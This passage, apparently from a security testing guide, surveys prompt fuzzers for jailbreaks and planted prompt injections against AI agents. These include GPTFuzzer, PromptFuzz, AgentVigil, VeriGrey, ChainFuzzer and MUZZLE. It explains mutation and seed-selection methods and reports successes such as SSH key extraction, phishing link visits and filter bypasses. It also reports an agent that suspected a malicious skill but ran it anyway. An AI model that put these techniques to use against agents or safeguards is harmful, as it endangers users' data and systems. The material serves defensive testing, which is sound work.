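All these tests become less reliable if a provider prepares for them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weak model to imitate a stronger one. A dishonest provider first builds its own version of the tester's classifier and uses it to find questions on which the weak model can already pass as the strong one. It then trains a small set of additional weights on the strong model's answers to such questions. In the experiments, the weak model consistently passed the fingerprint tests and remained useful for ordinary requests.

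The researchers' mathematical analysis explains why this can work. A small adjustment can't make a weak model match a strong one on every input, but it doesn't need to. For a single layer of weights, they show that

smallest expected error ≤ D² × (λ₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + λ₍ᵣ₊₂₎ + …)

D measures the difference between the two models' weights, r is the number of independent directions the adjustment can correct, and each λ measures how much the test questions vary in one direction. The λs are ordered from largest to smallest. If the questions are all alike, as in LLMmap's short list, most of the variation lies in the first r directions, so the sum over the remaining directions is small and imitation is easy.

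GhostPrint assumes that the provider knows the tester's method and the kind of questions asked, but not the exact questions. Varied, private questions should therefore make imitation harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 scenarios. The small model passed AgentProv's test on those scenarios but failed on 12 new ones. They tested only one pair of small models, and their imitation method was simpler than GhostPrint's. A provider could also recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

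An honest supplier can cause errors too. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify 14 models from their actions in a browser agent. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications, reached 96% for the most recognisable model. Performance fell almost to chance with a different harness, but training on both harnesses raised the average F1 score to 74–81%.

System prompts have a similar effect on questions and answers. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore chooses questions to suit the service and compares the candidate models with the service's replies. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidate models, it identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than its baseline, an earlier method.

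A tester should therefore report results for the full configuration: the provider, the advertised and identified model versions, the harness, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the sampling settings and the date. Someone testing a supplier's agent can't observe most of these and has to ask for them. If the fingerprint later changes, the old attack success rate may no longer apply, whether because of a new model or a new system prompt. Even if the fingerprint stays the same, the old result may not be safe to reuse. For example, the same model can do much more harm if the supplier gives the email assistant permission to make payments.

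## How a prompt fuzzer generates and selects its attacks

After recording the configuration, a tester needs hostile inputs to try on the agent. The tester can start with published attacks, but these stop working as models are updated. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a handwritten jailbreak that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on an updated version. Adding new text at the front made it work on both. A prompt fuzzer makes such changes automatically.

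### The fuzzing loop

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a planted email can make the email assistant send a resignation letter. The fuzzer goes through these steps:

1. **Collect seeds.** Each seed is a template for an injection, with a slot for the injection task.
2. **Choose a seed** from the pool.
3. **Mutate it** to produce a new variant.
4. **Run it.** The fuzzer fills the slot, plants the email in the simulated inbox and gives the agent an ordinary request, such as writing an out-of-office reply.
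5. **Score it.** The success check looks for the letter in the sent-mail folder.
6. **Update the pool.** The fuzzer keeps the variant if it did well and records the result for the seed it came from.

It then returns to step 2 and continues until the budget runs out.

A variant that works once may have succeeded by chance, or may work only with that combination of user request and injection task. Fuzzers therefore usually run each variant on several combinations and score it by the share that succeed. With 20 combinations, a fuzzer limited to 400 runs can test only 20 variants, so the choice of seed in step 2 matters a great deal.

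### Mutations that keep the meaning

Random character changes can crash an ordinary program, but they are of little use against a language model. The model will usually recover the meaning of an injection with a few changed characters, so the fuzzer only repeats the same attack, while heavier changes can destroy the instruction the model was meant to follow.

Yu and colleagues therefore used a language model to rewrite the templates. Their five kinds of mutation have become standard in later prompt fuzzers:

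- **Rephrase** changes the wording and sentence structure but keeps the meaning.
- **Shorten** condenses a template, which helps when it might exceed the target's input limit.
- **Expand** adds material. The researchers put it at the beginning, because models often failed to follow instructions to insert text inside a template.
- **Combine**, also called crossover, merges two templates into one.
- **Generate similar** produces a template in the same style with different content, such as a new fictional scenario.

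The rewriting model samples its words at random, so applying the same mutation to the same seed gives a different variant each time. The model doesn't have to be powerful, since rewriting a paragraph is easy.

### Reusing what worked or trying something new

If the fuzzer always mutates the seed with the best record, it may never discover that a neglected seed was better. If it gives every seed an equal share, it wastes runs on poor ones. A gambler has the same problem with a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown, and statisticians call it the multi-armed bandit problem. Many fuzzers use a solution called UCB1 (upper confidence bound), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. It gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

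score = observed success rate + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of tries so far across all seeds, n is the number for this seed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the fuzzer tries this seed more and grows slowly as it tries others.

Here is an invented example after 100 tries in total:

| Seed | Hits | Tries | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
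|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The fuzzer tries B even though B has never worked, because two failures are weak evidence against it. If B fails three more times, its score drops to about 1.36, just below A's, and the fuzzer returns to A.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If each try of a seed is independent and has the same chance of success, the probability that the seed's true success rate is above its score is at most 1/N⁴. The score is thus an optimistic estimate of the seed's success rate, and the fuzzer picks the seed with the highest score.

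A bonus this large suits a long search better than a short one. With 40 seeds and 400 runs, each seed gets about ten tries, and the bonus is still about 1.1 at the end. Two success rates can differ by at most 1, so the fuzzer would spread its runs almost evenly. Fuzzers therefore often multiply the bonus by an adjustable constant. With a constant of 0.2, A would score 0.59 and B 0.43, and the fuzzer would choose A. A tester with few runs should check this constant, because it can matter as much as the choice of method.

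### Searching a family tree of attacks

Yu and colleagues found that, in their setting, a fuzzer using UCB1 may keep returning to a seed that succeeds early, and most of the pool will soon consist of that seed's descendants. They turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which arranges the seeds in a tree. The original templates branch from a common root, and each successful variant becomes a child of the template it came from.

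To choose a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the highest-scoring child until it reaches a template with no children. It mutates that template and runs the result. It then updates the record of every template along the path, so a template's score also reflects how well its descendants have done.

In *LLM-Fuzzer*, which describes a later version of the fuzzer, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that both UCB1 and ordinary tree search draw most new templates from a few ancestors. To counter this, their fuzzer has a 10% chance at each step down the tree of stopping and mutating the template it has reached, which gives older templates another turn. It also subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each template on the path, so a variant that succeeds on every question earns 0.5 instead of 1 at the end of a path of five. Any success earns at least 0.2, however long the path.

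### Results on chatbots

GPTFuzzer looks for jailbreaks, not injections. Yu and colleagues started with 77 handwritten templates and 100 harmful questions. The templates worked well on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat the best one succeeded on only 20 questions, and 47 templates failed on all 100. The researchers report that fuzzing produced templates with success rates above 90% on both models, even when it started from templates that had failed.

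*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to direct prompt injection. The test used defences from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect a chatbot and try to get past other players' instructions. An attack succeeds if the chatbot reveals a secret code (extraction) or says a forbidden phrase (hijacking), so a text match can check for success.

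PromptFuzz works in two stages. In the preparation stage, it applies every mutation to each of 80 seeds and tries the results on 50 practice defences, which takes 20,000 runs for each type of attack. It keeps the best 50 seeds and gives each kind of mutation a weight based on its success rate. In the focus stage, it selects seeds by tree search and uses the weights to choose mutations. It also shows the rewriting model three earlier successes that resemble the current seed. It then tests each variant on 150 new defences, but stops early and leaves the variant out of the pool if it falls too far behind the best one so far.

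The target was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers gave PromptFuzz and an adapted GPTFuzzer the same budget, up to 150,000 queries for each type of attack:

| Attacks | Best single prompt, extraction | Best single prompt, hijacking | Defences broken by any prompt, extraction | Defences broken by any prompt, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 seeds, unchanged | 20.7% | 18.0% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPTFuzzer, adapted | 35.3% | 52.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
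| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 75.3% | 92.9% | 98.5% |

Fuzzing's biggest gain was in finding single prompts that work against many defences. The seeds together already broke three-quarters or more of the defences, so fuzzing could add less to the total number broken. Some of that smaller gain may come from making more attempts, since the seeds allowed 80 attempts against each defence and the fuzzers' budget allowed up to about 1,000. The comparison between the two fuzzers is fairer because their budgets were equal.

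The researchers also optimised attacks on four small public models using the models' weights, then tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks transferred poorly, and the best of these prompts broke only 0.7% of the defences in extraction and 3.3% in hijacking.

### Moving the search to agents

A jailbreak fuzzer writes the whole prompt and gets an answer at once, but a fuzzer for planted injections controls only one piece of text, which the agent may read several steps into its task. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer of the second kind. It assumes an attacker who can use the agent like any customer, practise on similar tasks and plant text in outside data, but who learns only whether the attack succeeded. If almost every early attempt fails, the fuzzer has no basis for preferring one seed to another, and its search becomes close to random.

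AgentVigil begins with a set of attack templates that already work fairly often. The researchers collected them from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. Some assign the model a role, some imitate the markers that separate parts of its input, and others disguise the instruction to avoid detection. The templates have slots for the attacker's goal, the user's task and the model's name.

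A fingerprint can supply the model's name for its slot in the template, although Wang and colleagues don't measure how much this helps. The slot for the user's task can make a test too pessimistic, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually doesn't know what the stranger will ask it to do next. A tester should check whether the most successful templates depend on knowing the user's task.

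The mutations are the same five kinds, which AgentVigil chooses at random and GPT-4o-mini carries out. Scoring is where it differs most from GPTFuzzer. According to the preprint of *AGENTVIGIL* (2025), the score of a variant is

score = (successes + C × new successes) ÷ combinations tried

A combination is one user task paired with one injection task. A success is new if no earlier variant in the same search had broken that combination, and C sets how much weight new successes get. In an invented example with C = 1 and 40 combinations, a variant that breaks 12 combinations, all broken before, scores 0.30. A variant that breaks 8, six of them for the first time, scores 0.35 and ranks higher. The fuzzer can therefore make progress even when a variant's overall success rate is modest.

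To select a seed, AgentVigil adds an uncertainty bonus like the one in UCB1 to this score. It keeps a family tree but compares all the seeds at once instead of descending from the root. It then takes the seed with the highest total, or the top two if it is going to combine them. Each new variant counts as a visit to all its ancestors, which reduces their bonuses and directs the search toward less explored families. Wang and colleagues chose this simpler form of tree search because testing each variant takes many agent runs, and a deep tree would require too many.

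### What AgentVigil found

On AgentDojo, Wang and colleagues used 142 combinations for the search and set aside 173 for a later test. The agent ran on o3-mini. AgentVigil made three variants in each of ten rounds and tried each variant on a random quarter of the user and injection tasks. It used AgentDojo's own programs to check whether an attack succeeded.

The second benchmark, VWA-adv, tests web agents that work with text and images, for example on shopping sites. An attacker may try to deceive the agent about an object, such as its colour, or make it do something else, such as add an item to the cart. The researchers used only text attacks. They ran the search on 99 tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, making ten variants in each of ten rounds.

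| Benchmark and model | Benchmark's handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's starting corpus | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

These results are nearly double the baselines, as Wang and colleagues say, but most of the gain on AgentDojo came before the search began. The starting corpus accounts for 25 of the 33 percentage points and the fuzzing for eight. On VWA-adv, the fuzzing appears to add 16 points, but the paper also reports that the five best prompts succeeded on 60% of the same tasks, which would reduce the fuzzing's gain to six points.

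The 71% figure for AgentDojo is the share of combinations in which at least one of the five best prompts works. This measure suits an attacker who can send five emails, but it is not the success rate of a single email. A baseline with fewer attempts per combination would look weaker for that reason alone.

The results also varied with the agent's environment. On the AgentDojo combinations set aside for testing, AgentVigil succeeded on 97% in Slack (compared with 70% for the handwritten attacks), 83% in travel (50%), 60% in the office workspace (22%) and 38% in banking (23%). Someone testing an email assistant would learn more from the workspace figures than from the overall average.

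In an ablation study, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of AgentVigil to see what each contributed. When they replaced its corpus with AgentDojo's handwritten prompts, the search stopped improving after about four rounds. When they kept the corpus but chose seeds at random, the search improved much more slowly. The second test removed both the scoring and the tree search, so it can't show which of them mattered. A tester could try the scoring rule first, since it is simpler to add to an existing fuzzer.

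In a demonstration outside the benchmarks, the researchers set up a local copy of an online shop and planted a review from an ordinary customer account. A web agent looking for reviews of a screen protector read it and visited whatever address it contained, including addresses that stood in for phishing sites.

### Trying the same attacks on other tasks and models

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attacks had become too specialised by running the five best prompts from each search on tasks they had set aside. They also replaced the agent's model.

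| Benchmark | Model | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (used in the search) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
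| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The prompts worked nearly as well on new tasks as on those used in the search, but less consistently on other models. They were less effective than the handwritten attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both benchmarks and against GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The researchers suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts. If so, a search that rewards success on an OpenAI model would move away from the prompts that work on Claude. A tester who can't run the fuzzer on the agent itself should therefore keep some simple, unmodified seeds in the final test.

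Defences had a similar effect. One defence in AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request after every tool call, reduced the success rate of AgentVigil's prompts on o3-mini from 71% to 12%, below the 21% of the handwritten attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran the search again on the protected agent, the success rate rose to 74%. The 12% measured how well the defence stopped attacks developed without it, and was very little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who could practise on the protected agent. This is a further reason to test with the production defences switched on.

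Newer models have superseded all the models tested in these experiments, so the percentages don't indicate how often current agents fail. The comparisons within each experiment are more likely to remain useful, especially the finding that a large share of the result came from the seeds.

### Random edits and refusals

A more recent study, *Open, Closed and Broken*, used much cruder mutations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published it in March 2026. It tested whether models still refuse harmful questions after small random edits, using four questions about how to build a weapon or explosive. The fuzzer produced 100 versions of each question, each with up to 50 edits that added, repeated or removed words, phrases and line breaks.

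Unit 42 says this method is inspired by genetic algorithms, which score a population of inputs for fitness, then mutate and combine the fittest to produce the next generation. As Unit 42 describes it, however, the fuzzer makes all its edits before it sends anything to the model and calculates fitness only afterwards. It can repeat the process if nothing works. The edits change the wording step by step, but the model's answers don't guide them, so the experiment is closer to random testing than to the searches described above.

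The four targets, which Unit 42 doesn't name, dated from 2024 and 2025. For the three models that answer questions, an attack succeeded if the answer contained information about the weapon's ingredients. For the content filter, which only labels prompts as harmful or benign, it succeeded if the filter chose "benign". The table gives the number of successes out of 100:

| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
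|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| Open model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Open model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Open content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

The two open models were far apart, and the closed model fell between them on three of the four questions, so whether a model's weights were public was a poor guide to how well it refused. Testing only one question can also mislead, because the success rate against the closed model was 5% for "bomb" but 90% for "torpedo".

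Some of the 90% might be answers like an encyclopedia-style description of a torpedo's parts, which could count as a success without helping anyone build one. Unit 42 says the edits preserve the question's meaning, but deleting and adding words at random may sometimes destroy it, and a filter that labels nonsense as benign has not made an error. The study also doesn't give results for the unedited questions, so readers can't tell how much the edits contributed. The 97% in the headline of Intelligibberish's *Your AI's Safety Filter Fails 97% of the Time Under Fuzzing* (2026) comes from testing one filter on four questions, so it doesn't establish a failure rate for safety filters in general.

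Random edits may be better at getting past refusals than at making injections work. To get past a filter, a harmful question only has to look unfamiliar while remaining understandable. An injection also has to make the agent abandon its task, and adding stray phrases to an email gives the agent no reason to do that. Unit 42 tested no agents or complete applications, but it argues that keeping an application within its intended scope may be harder than blocking harmful requests, because an out-of-scope request can look harmless on its own.

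### One technique in many wordings

All these searches favor attacks that resemble their seeds and score well, so a fuzzer can produce hundreds of successful attacks that use one technique in different words. If the first email to divert the assistant pretends to come from the IT department, the fuzzer will rephrase it, shorten it and combine it with others. Many of the variants will work for the same reason, so a tester who reports 60 successful attacks may have found only one weakness.

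A fuzzer's mutations tend to reuse techniques that its pool of templates already contains. Rephrasing, shortening or expanding a template usually leaves its technique unchanged, and combining two templates only joins existing techniques. Generating a similar template changes the story but keeps the style. PromptFuzz reinforces this tendency by giving the rewriting model earlier successes as examples. AgentVigil rewards variants that succeed on new combinations of tasks, but a familiar technique can do that after a small change in wording. The fuzzer will also keep refining a failed variant if the success check wrongly counts it as a success.

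The safeguards in LLM-Fuzzer spread the search over more families, but two families can still use the same technique. It is more reliable to start with seeds of clearly different kinds and reserve part of the budget for each. With eight techniques and 400 runs, the tester could guarantee each technique 25 runs and let the fuzzer distribute the other 200 by score. The tester can then trace each successful attack to its original seed and report both the number of successful attacks and the number of techniques that worked. If 55 of 60 successes come from one seed, the other techniques have either failed or had too few runs to judge. These counts depend on how the tester distinguishes techniques, so PIPETTE's measure of variety will be useful when interpreting a retest.

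Feedback stays sparse even when the seeds are varied. An injection that nearly works scores no better than one the assistant ignores, unless the fuzzer also records the assistant's tool calls.

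## Using tool calls to guide the fuzzer

A fuzzer that counts only successful attacks can't distinguish good seeds from bad ones until an attack succeeds. Suppose each variant of a planted email has a 1% chance of making the assistant send the resignation letter. The chance that 100 runs all fail is then 37%.

Branch coverage guides grey-box fuzzers for ordinary software, but it doesn't solve this problem for agents because the harness runs much the same code whatever the model does. A fuzzer guided by branch coverage might even favor an input that only made the harness retry a slow connection.

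### Recording which tools the agent calls

VeriGrey, a fuzzer Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the sequence of tool calls as feedback instead. The tester first adds a wrapper to each of the agent's tools. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper records the tool's name and arguments, then runs the tool as usual. In a Python agent, adding the wrapper takes one extra line wherever the code calls a tool.

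VeriGrey starts with one seed for each injection task, all written in the same template. It runs these seeds and stores the tool sequences they produce. Then it repeatedly picks a seed, makes variants of it and runs them. It saves any successful variant as a finding. A failed variant becomes a new seed if it produces a tool sequence not yet in the store. VeriGrey discards the other failures.

For example, an email assistant asked for an out-of-office reply might normally list the recent emails, open one and save a draft. Here are two planted emails that both fail to get the resignation letter sent, counting only the names of the tools:

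| Planted email | Tools the assistant calls | What a black-box fuzzer records | What VeriGrey does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | List emails, open email, save draft | Failure | Discards it |
| Second | List emails, open email, look up contact, save draft | Failure | Keeps it as a seed |

The second email made the assistant look up the chief executive's address, which it would need for the letter.

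VeriGrey also decides how many variants to make from a seed. It makes one if the seed caused a call to a tool that no earlier input had used, another if one tool directly followed another for the first time, and another if the whole sequence of calls was new. The second email gets all three variants. If a later email makes the assistant look up the address and then reopen the email before saving the draft, it gets only two, because the calls came in a new order but used no new tool.

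To make a variant, VeriGrey gives a language model the failed injection, the tool calls it produced, the injection task and the user's task. The model has to invent a reason why the user's task can't be finished without the injection task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. The tool calls help the model work out why the injection failed. If the agent worked only on the user's task, the invented reason was unconvincing. If the agent tried to carry out the injection task and failed, it probably needed more detailed instructions.

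### How much the tool calls contribute

Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey and a black-box baseline on all 97 of AgentDojo's original user tasks. Each search had up to 100 agent runs to complete an average of 8.7 injection tasks. The results are the share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once during the search:

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
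|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 | 88% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 | 29% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 | 21% |

The "33% additional efficacy" reported for GPT-4.1 in the paper's abstract is a gain of 33 percentage points, the largest of the three. In AgentDojo's office workspace, the environment closest to the email assistant, VeriGrey raised the figure for GPT-4.1 from 16.1% to 48.2%. These percentages don't measure the chance that a single planted email works, because each injection task could have many attempts.

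The baseline was weaker than the best black-box fuzzers. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a tool inspired by it. Their version adds every variant to the pool and mutates each seed once, without AgentVigil's scoring or seed selection. AgentVigil itself might have come closer to VeriGrey's performance.

The two fuzzers also differ in how they word their injections. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues switched off one part of VeriGrey at a time, using GPT-4.1:

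| Version | All tasks | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Without context bridging | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Black-box baseline | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

Removing the feedback lowered the success rate by 11.1 percentage points. Removing context bridging lowered it by 26.7 points (the paper reports 25.8, but its totals give 26.7). Most of VeriGrey's advantage over the baseline therefore came from the wording of the injections. The feedback mattered most on hard tasks, where the success rate fell by half without it. Hard tasks usually take more steps, so the tool calls can show when an attack has made partial progress.

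Context bridging assumes that the attacker knows or can guess the user's task, as do AgentVigil's templates with a slot for that task. Someone who runs a security scanner for coding agents can guess it, because users call the scanner after changing code. To simulate an attack emailed by a stranger, a tester could give the rewriting model only a general description of what the assistant does.

A weak search can also make a defence look better than it is. On a third of the AgentDojo tasks, Zhang and colleagues added the defence that AgentVigil had overcome, which repeats the user's request after every tool call. The baseline's success rate fell from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tester using only the baseline would have concluded that the defence stopped more than half of the attacks.

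### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The agent had to fix a bug and then run a security scan, and the attacker controlled the scanner's reply. Each fuzzer had 100 runs in total for ten injection tasks. VeriGrey completed nine and the baseline completed six. Five of the tasks were hard ones that involved files or settings outside the agent's working folder, and VeriGrey completed four of these while the baseline completed one.

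One hard task was to extract the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Two of VeriGrey's injections persuaded the agent to try, but it failed both times. Each attempt used a new shell command, and a later one succeeded. A fuzzer that counted only successes would have treated the first two attempts as ordinary failures. Neither fuzzer got the agent to install a scheduled job that downloads and runs a program. The agent first had to install the scheduling software, and none of the injections got it to do so.

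The test used one bug report and let the agent act without asking for approval. In normal use, a person might have noticed and blocked some of these commands.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable skills. From 74 skills that security scanners had flagged, they chose ten whose malicious behaviour would be visible in the agent's trajectory. With each of the three models tested, only one of the ten original skills succeeded. VeriGrey could run the assistant up to 20 times per skill and found working variants of all ten skills with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

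Some of these variants presented a malicious installation as an ordinary setup step, or added an invented example of the malicious package in use. Another stressed that the skill needed no manual intervention. The assistant recognised this description as a likely attack but ran the command anyway, so a tester who judged the run by the assistant's stated suspicions would have missed the harm.

The test had no black-box baseline for OpenClaw, so it can't show how much the tool calls helped. It does show that an agent's resistance to known malicious skills is a poor predictor of its resistance to reworded ones.

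### Following data from one tool to the next

VeriGrey learns which tool sequences are possible by running the agent. A developer who has the tools' source code can also look for dangerous sequences before running anything. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger run code on the user's computer.

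ChainFuzzer looks for such chains in four steps:

1. **Find the dangerous operations.** It scans the tools' code for functions that run commands or code, send network requests, query databases or fill in page templates. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can reach one of these functions.
2. **Work backward.** It looks for tools whose output could become that input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would use.
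3. **Make the agent follow the chain.** A language model writes a request that leads the agent through the tools in order. If the agent takes another route, ChainFuzzer compares its tool calls with the intended chain and repairs the request. It accepts a request after five successful runs in a row.
4. **Add the attack.** ChainFuzzer puts hostile text in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the text and tries again.

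Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agent's model. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 candidate chains from the applications' 998 tools. It found working requests for 2,213 of the chains and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 302 (82.74%) needed more than one tool.

The standard of proof depended on the operation:

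| Dangerous operation | Vulnerabilities | What counted as confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Running a system command | 121 | The hostile text influenced what reached the command function |
| Sending a network request | 97 | The hostile text directed the request to an internal or designated test address |
| Running program code | 79 | The text reached the function and a test effect appeared |
| Querying a database | 45 | The text reached the query and had a visible effect, such as extra rows or a telltale error |
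| Filling in a page template | 23 | The text reached the template and its effect appeared in the output |

The largest group has the weakest test because the command doesn't need to have a visible effect. The five successful runs in step 3 apply only to the request that leads the agent through the chain, not to the attack itself. Wu and colleagues provide some separate evidence that the attacks can be repeated. For 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities, they ran five altered versions of the hostile text, and 88.6% of these runs succeeded. When they repeated the unaltered text five times, only 18.2% of runs succeeded.

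The hostile text came from the user in 225 of the 365 cases and from outside content in the other 140. A malicious user is a serious threat to a hosted agent that serves the public, but matters much less when people run an agent on their own computers. For an email assistant that only its owner can talk to, the 140 cases involving outside content are the relevant ones. Even these depend on a request written to lead the agent through a particular chain, so they show that a dangerous route exists, but not how often ordinary requests would lead the agent along it.

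The whole test took 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens (the units of text that models process), and ChainFuzzer found 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens. Wu and colleagues compared ChainFuzzer only with reduced versions of itself, so it is hard to say whether this is efficient. The comparisons do show that each removed part was useful. ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities without searching for chains, 96 without repairing requests, and 132 without changing the hostile text.

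ChainFuzzer mainly helps developers by recording the route from the hostile text to the dangerous operation, which shows where a check could block the attack. It needs the tools' source code to find that route, so it requires more access than ordinary grey-box testing.

### Choosing where to plant text on a web page

A web agent may see dozens of places where a stranger can write. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's trajectory to choose among them. It first runs the user's task without an attack and records which parts of each page the agent encounters. A language model then ranks these places by how visible they are to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to write there, and how much text would fit. For example, a comment on an issue ranks above a page that only an administrator can edit.

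MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked location and runs the task again to see where the text appears in the model's input. It can then try different injections by sending only that input to the model, which takes much less computation than running the whole agent. This requires knowing which model the agent uses, so fingerprinting could help if the supplier doesn't say.

When the full attack fails, MUZZLE checks whether the injected text reached the model in full. If it did, MUZZLE rewrites it. If the text was missing or cut off, MUZZLE tries injecting it in the next place.

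The tests used simulated versions of four web applications: a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database manager. Comments and replies worked best. New forum posts usually failed because other posts pushed them down the page before the agent arrived.

Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, all checked by hand. But 44 is also the total number of successful runs in their results, and many of those runs pursued the same goal against the same application. The figure is better read as 44 successes in 100 runs of MUZZLE than as 44 separate weaknesses. In another 27 runs, the agent adopted the attacker's goal but didn't complete it. A fuzzer that counted only completed attacks would have treated these runs the same as the 29 in which the agent ignored the injection.

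The partial results also differ between models. On the forum, GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs and completed it in seven. GPT-4.1 adopted it in only ten runs but did more harm because it completed the goal in all ten. Counting only adopted goals would instead make GPT-4o look slightly worse.

MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of repeated tests, compared with 20% for fixed templates from an earlier benchmark. However, Syros and colleagues chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, which favours MUZZLE. The agents also had no dedicated defences against injection and ran on models that newer ones have since replaced. MUZZLE's method for choosing where to place attacks may remain useful after these success rates are out of date. *Conartist* (2026) describes an adaptation of the method for agents that operate a computer. The adaptation also prefers places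 the agent visits during normal work. To limit the cost, it tries at most three places and makes at most three attempts per case.

### A browser fuzzer with projected results

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer that runs inside the browser. It opens each hostile page in a new tab, activates the AI assistant and checks whether the assistant clicks a planted link or button. A language model uses the results of recent attempts to write the next page.

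The paper provides no evidence of how often commercial AI browsers fail. According to its abstract, even the best AI browsers and extensions failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round, but the body of the paper labels the table with these figures "illustrative" and the success rates "projected". The success rates for attacks written by three different models (5%, 8% and 15%) are also example data. Cohen built a simplified agent for the demonstration, and he writes that the results don't reflect the security of any particular product.

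Cohen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Seraphic's *How To Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities with In-Browser AI Fuzzer* identifies him as co-founder and chief technology officer of the browser security company, whose platform hosts the tool.

The planted link is still useful because the browser can detect a click directly, so the tester needs no language model to judge the result. But Cohen mentions simple agents that would click anything labelled as a button, so a click doesn't prove that the attack caused it. The check also misses attacks that cause no click, such as one that puts a false warning in a page summary.

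### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also call the wrong tool, or call the right one incorrectly, because the tool's description is poor. Suppose the email assistant's calendar tool asks for a date without specifying the format. A user asks for a meeting on 3 April, the assistant enters "03/04", and the tool books 4 March. Nobody attacked the assistant, but it failed to finish the task and took a harmful action.

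ToolFuzz, released in 2025, looks for problems of this kind by testing whether tools behave as their documentation describes. According to *PALADIN* (2025), a paper about agents that recover from tool failures, ToolFuzz was tested on 32 tools from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and 35 custom tools. It found more than 20 times as many failures related to tool specifications as methods based on prompt engineering. This ratio only compares two ways of finding such failures, not how common they are in everyday use.

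Testers should look for these faults before they fuzz for injections. An assistant that can't use the sending tool because the tool's description is wrong will appear to resist attacks that may work once the developer corrects the description.

### What tool sequences miss

Someone testing a supplier's hosted agent often can't record its tool calls. VeriGrey needs a wrapper around each tool, and MUZZLE needs to read the traffic between the agent and its model. The tester may still recover part of the sequence of calls from accounts and services they control. For example, an account's drafts folder shows whether the agent began a letter, and a calendar service run by the tester can log each request it receives. These records give the fuzzer some sign of progress, but they miss any step that leaves no trace outside the agent.

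A new sequence can also be harmless. The assistant might open the same email twice because the model's choices vary from run to run, and the fuzzer would then waste runs on an injection that had no effect. To reduce this problem, testers can first run the user's task several times without an attack and store those sequences. The fuzzer will then ignore the most common variations, although it will still treat rare ones as new.

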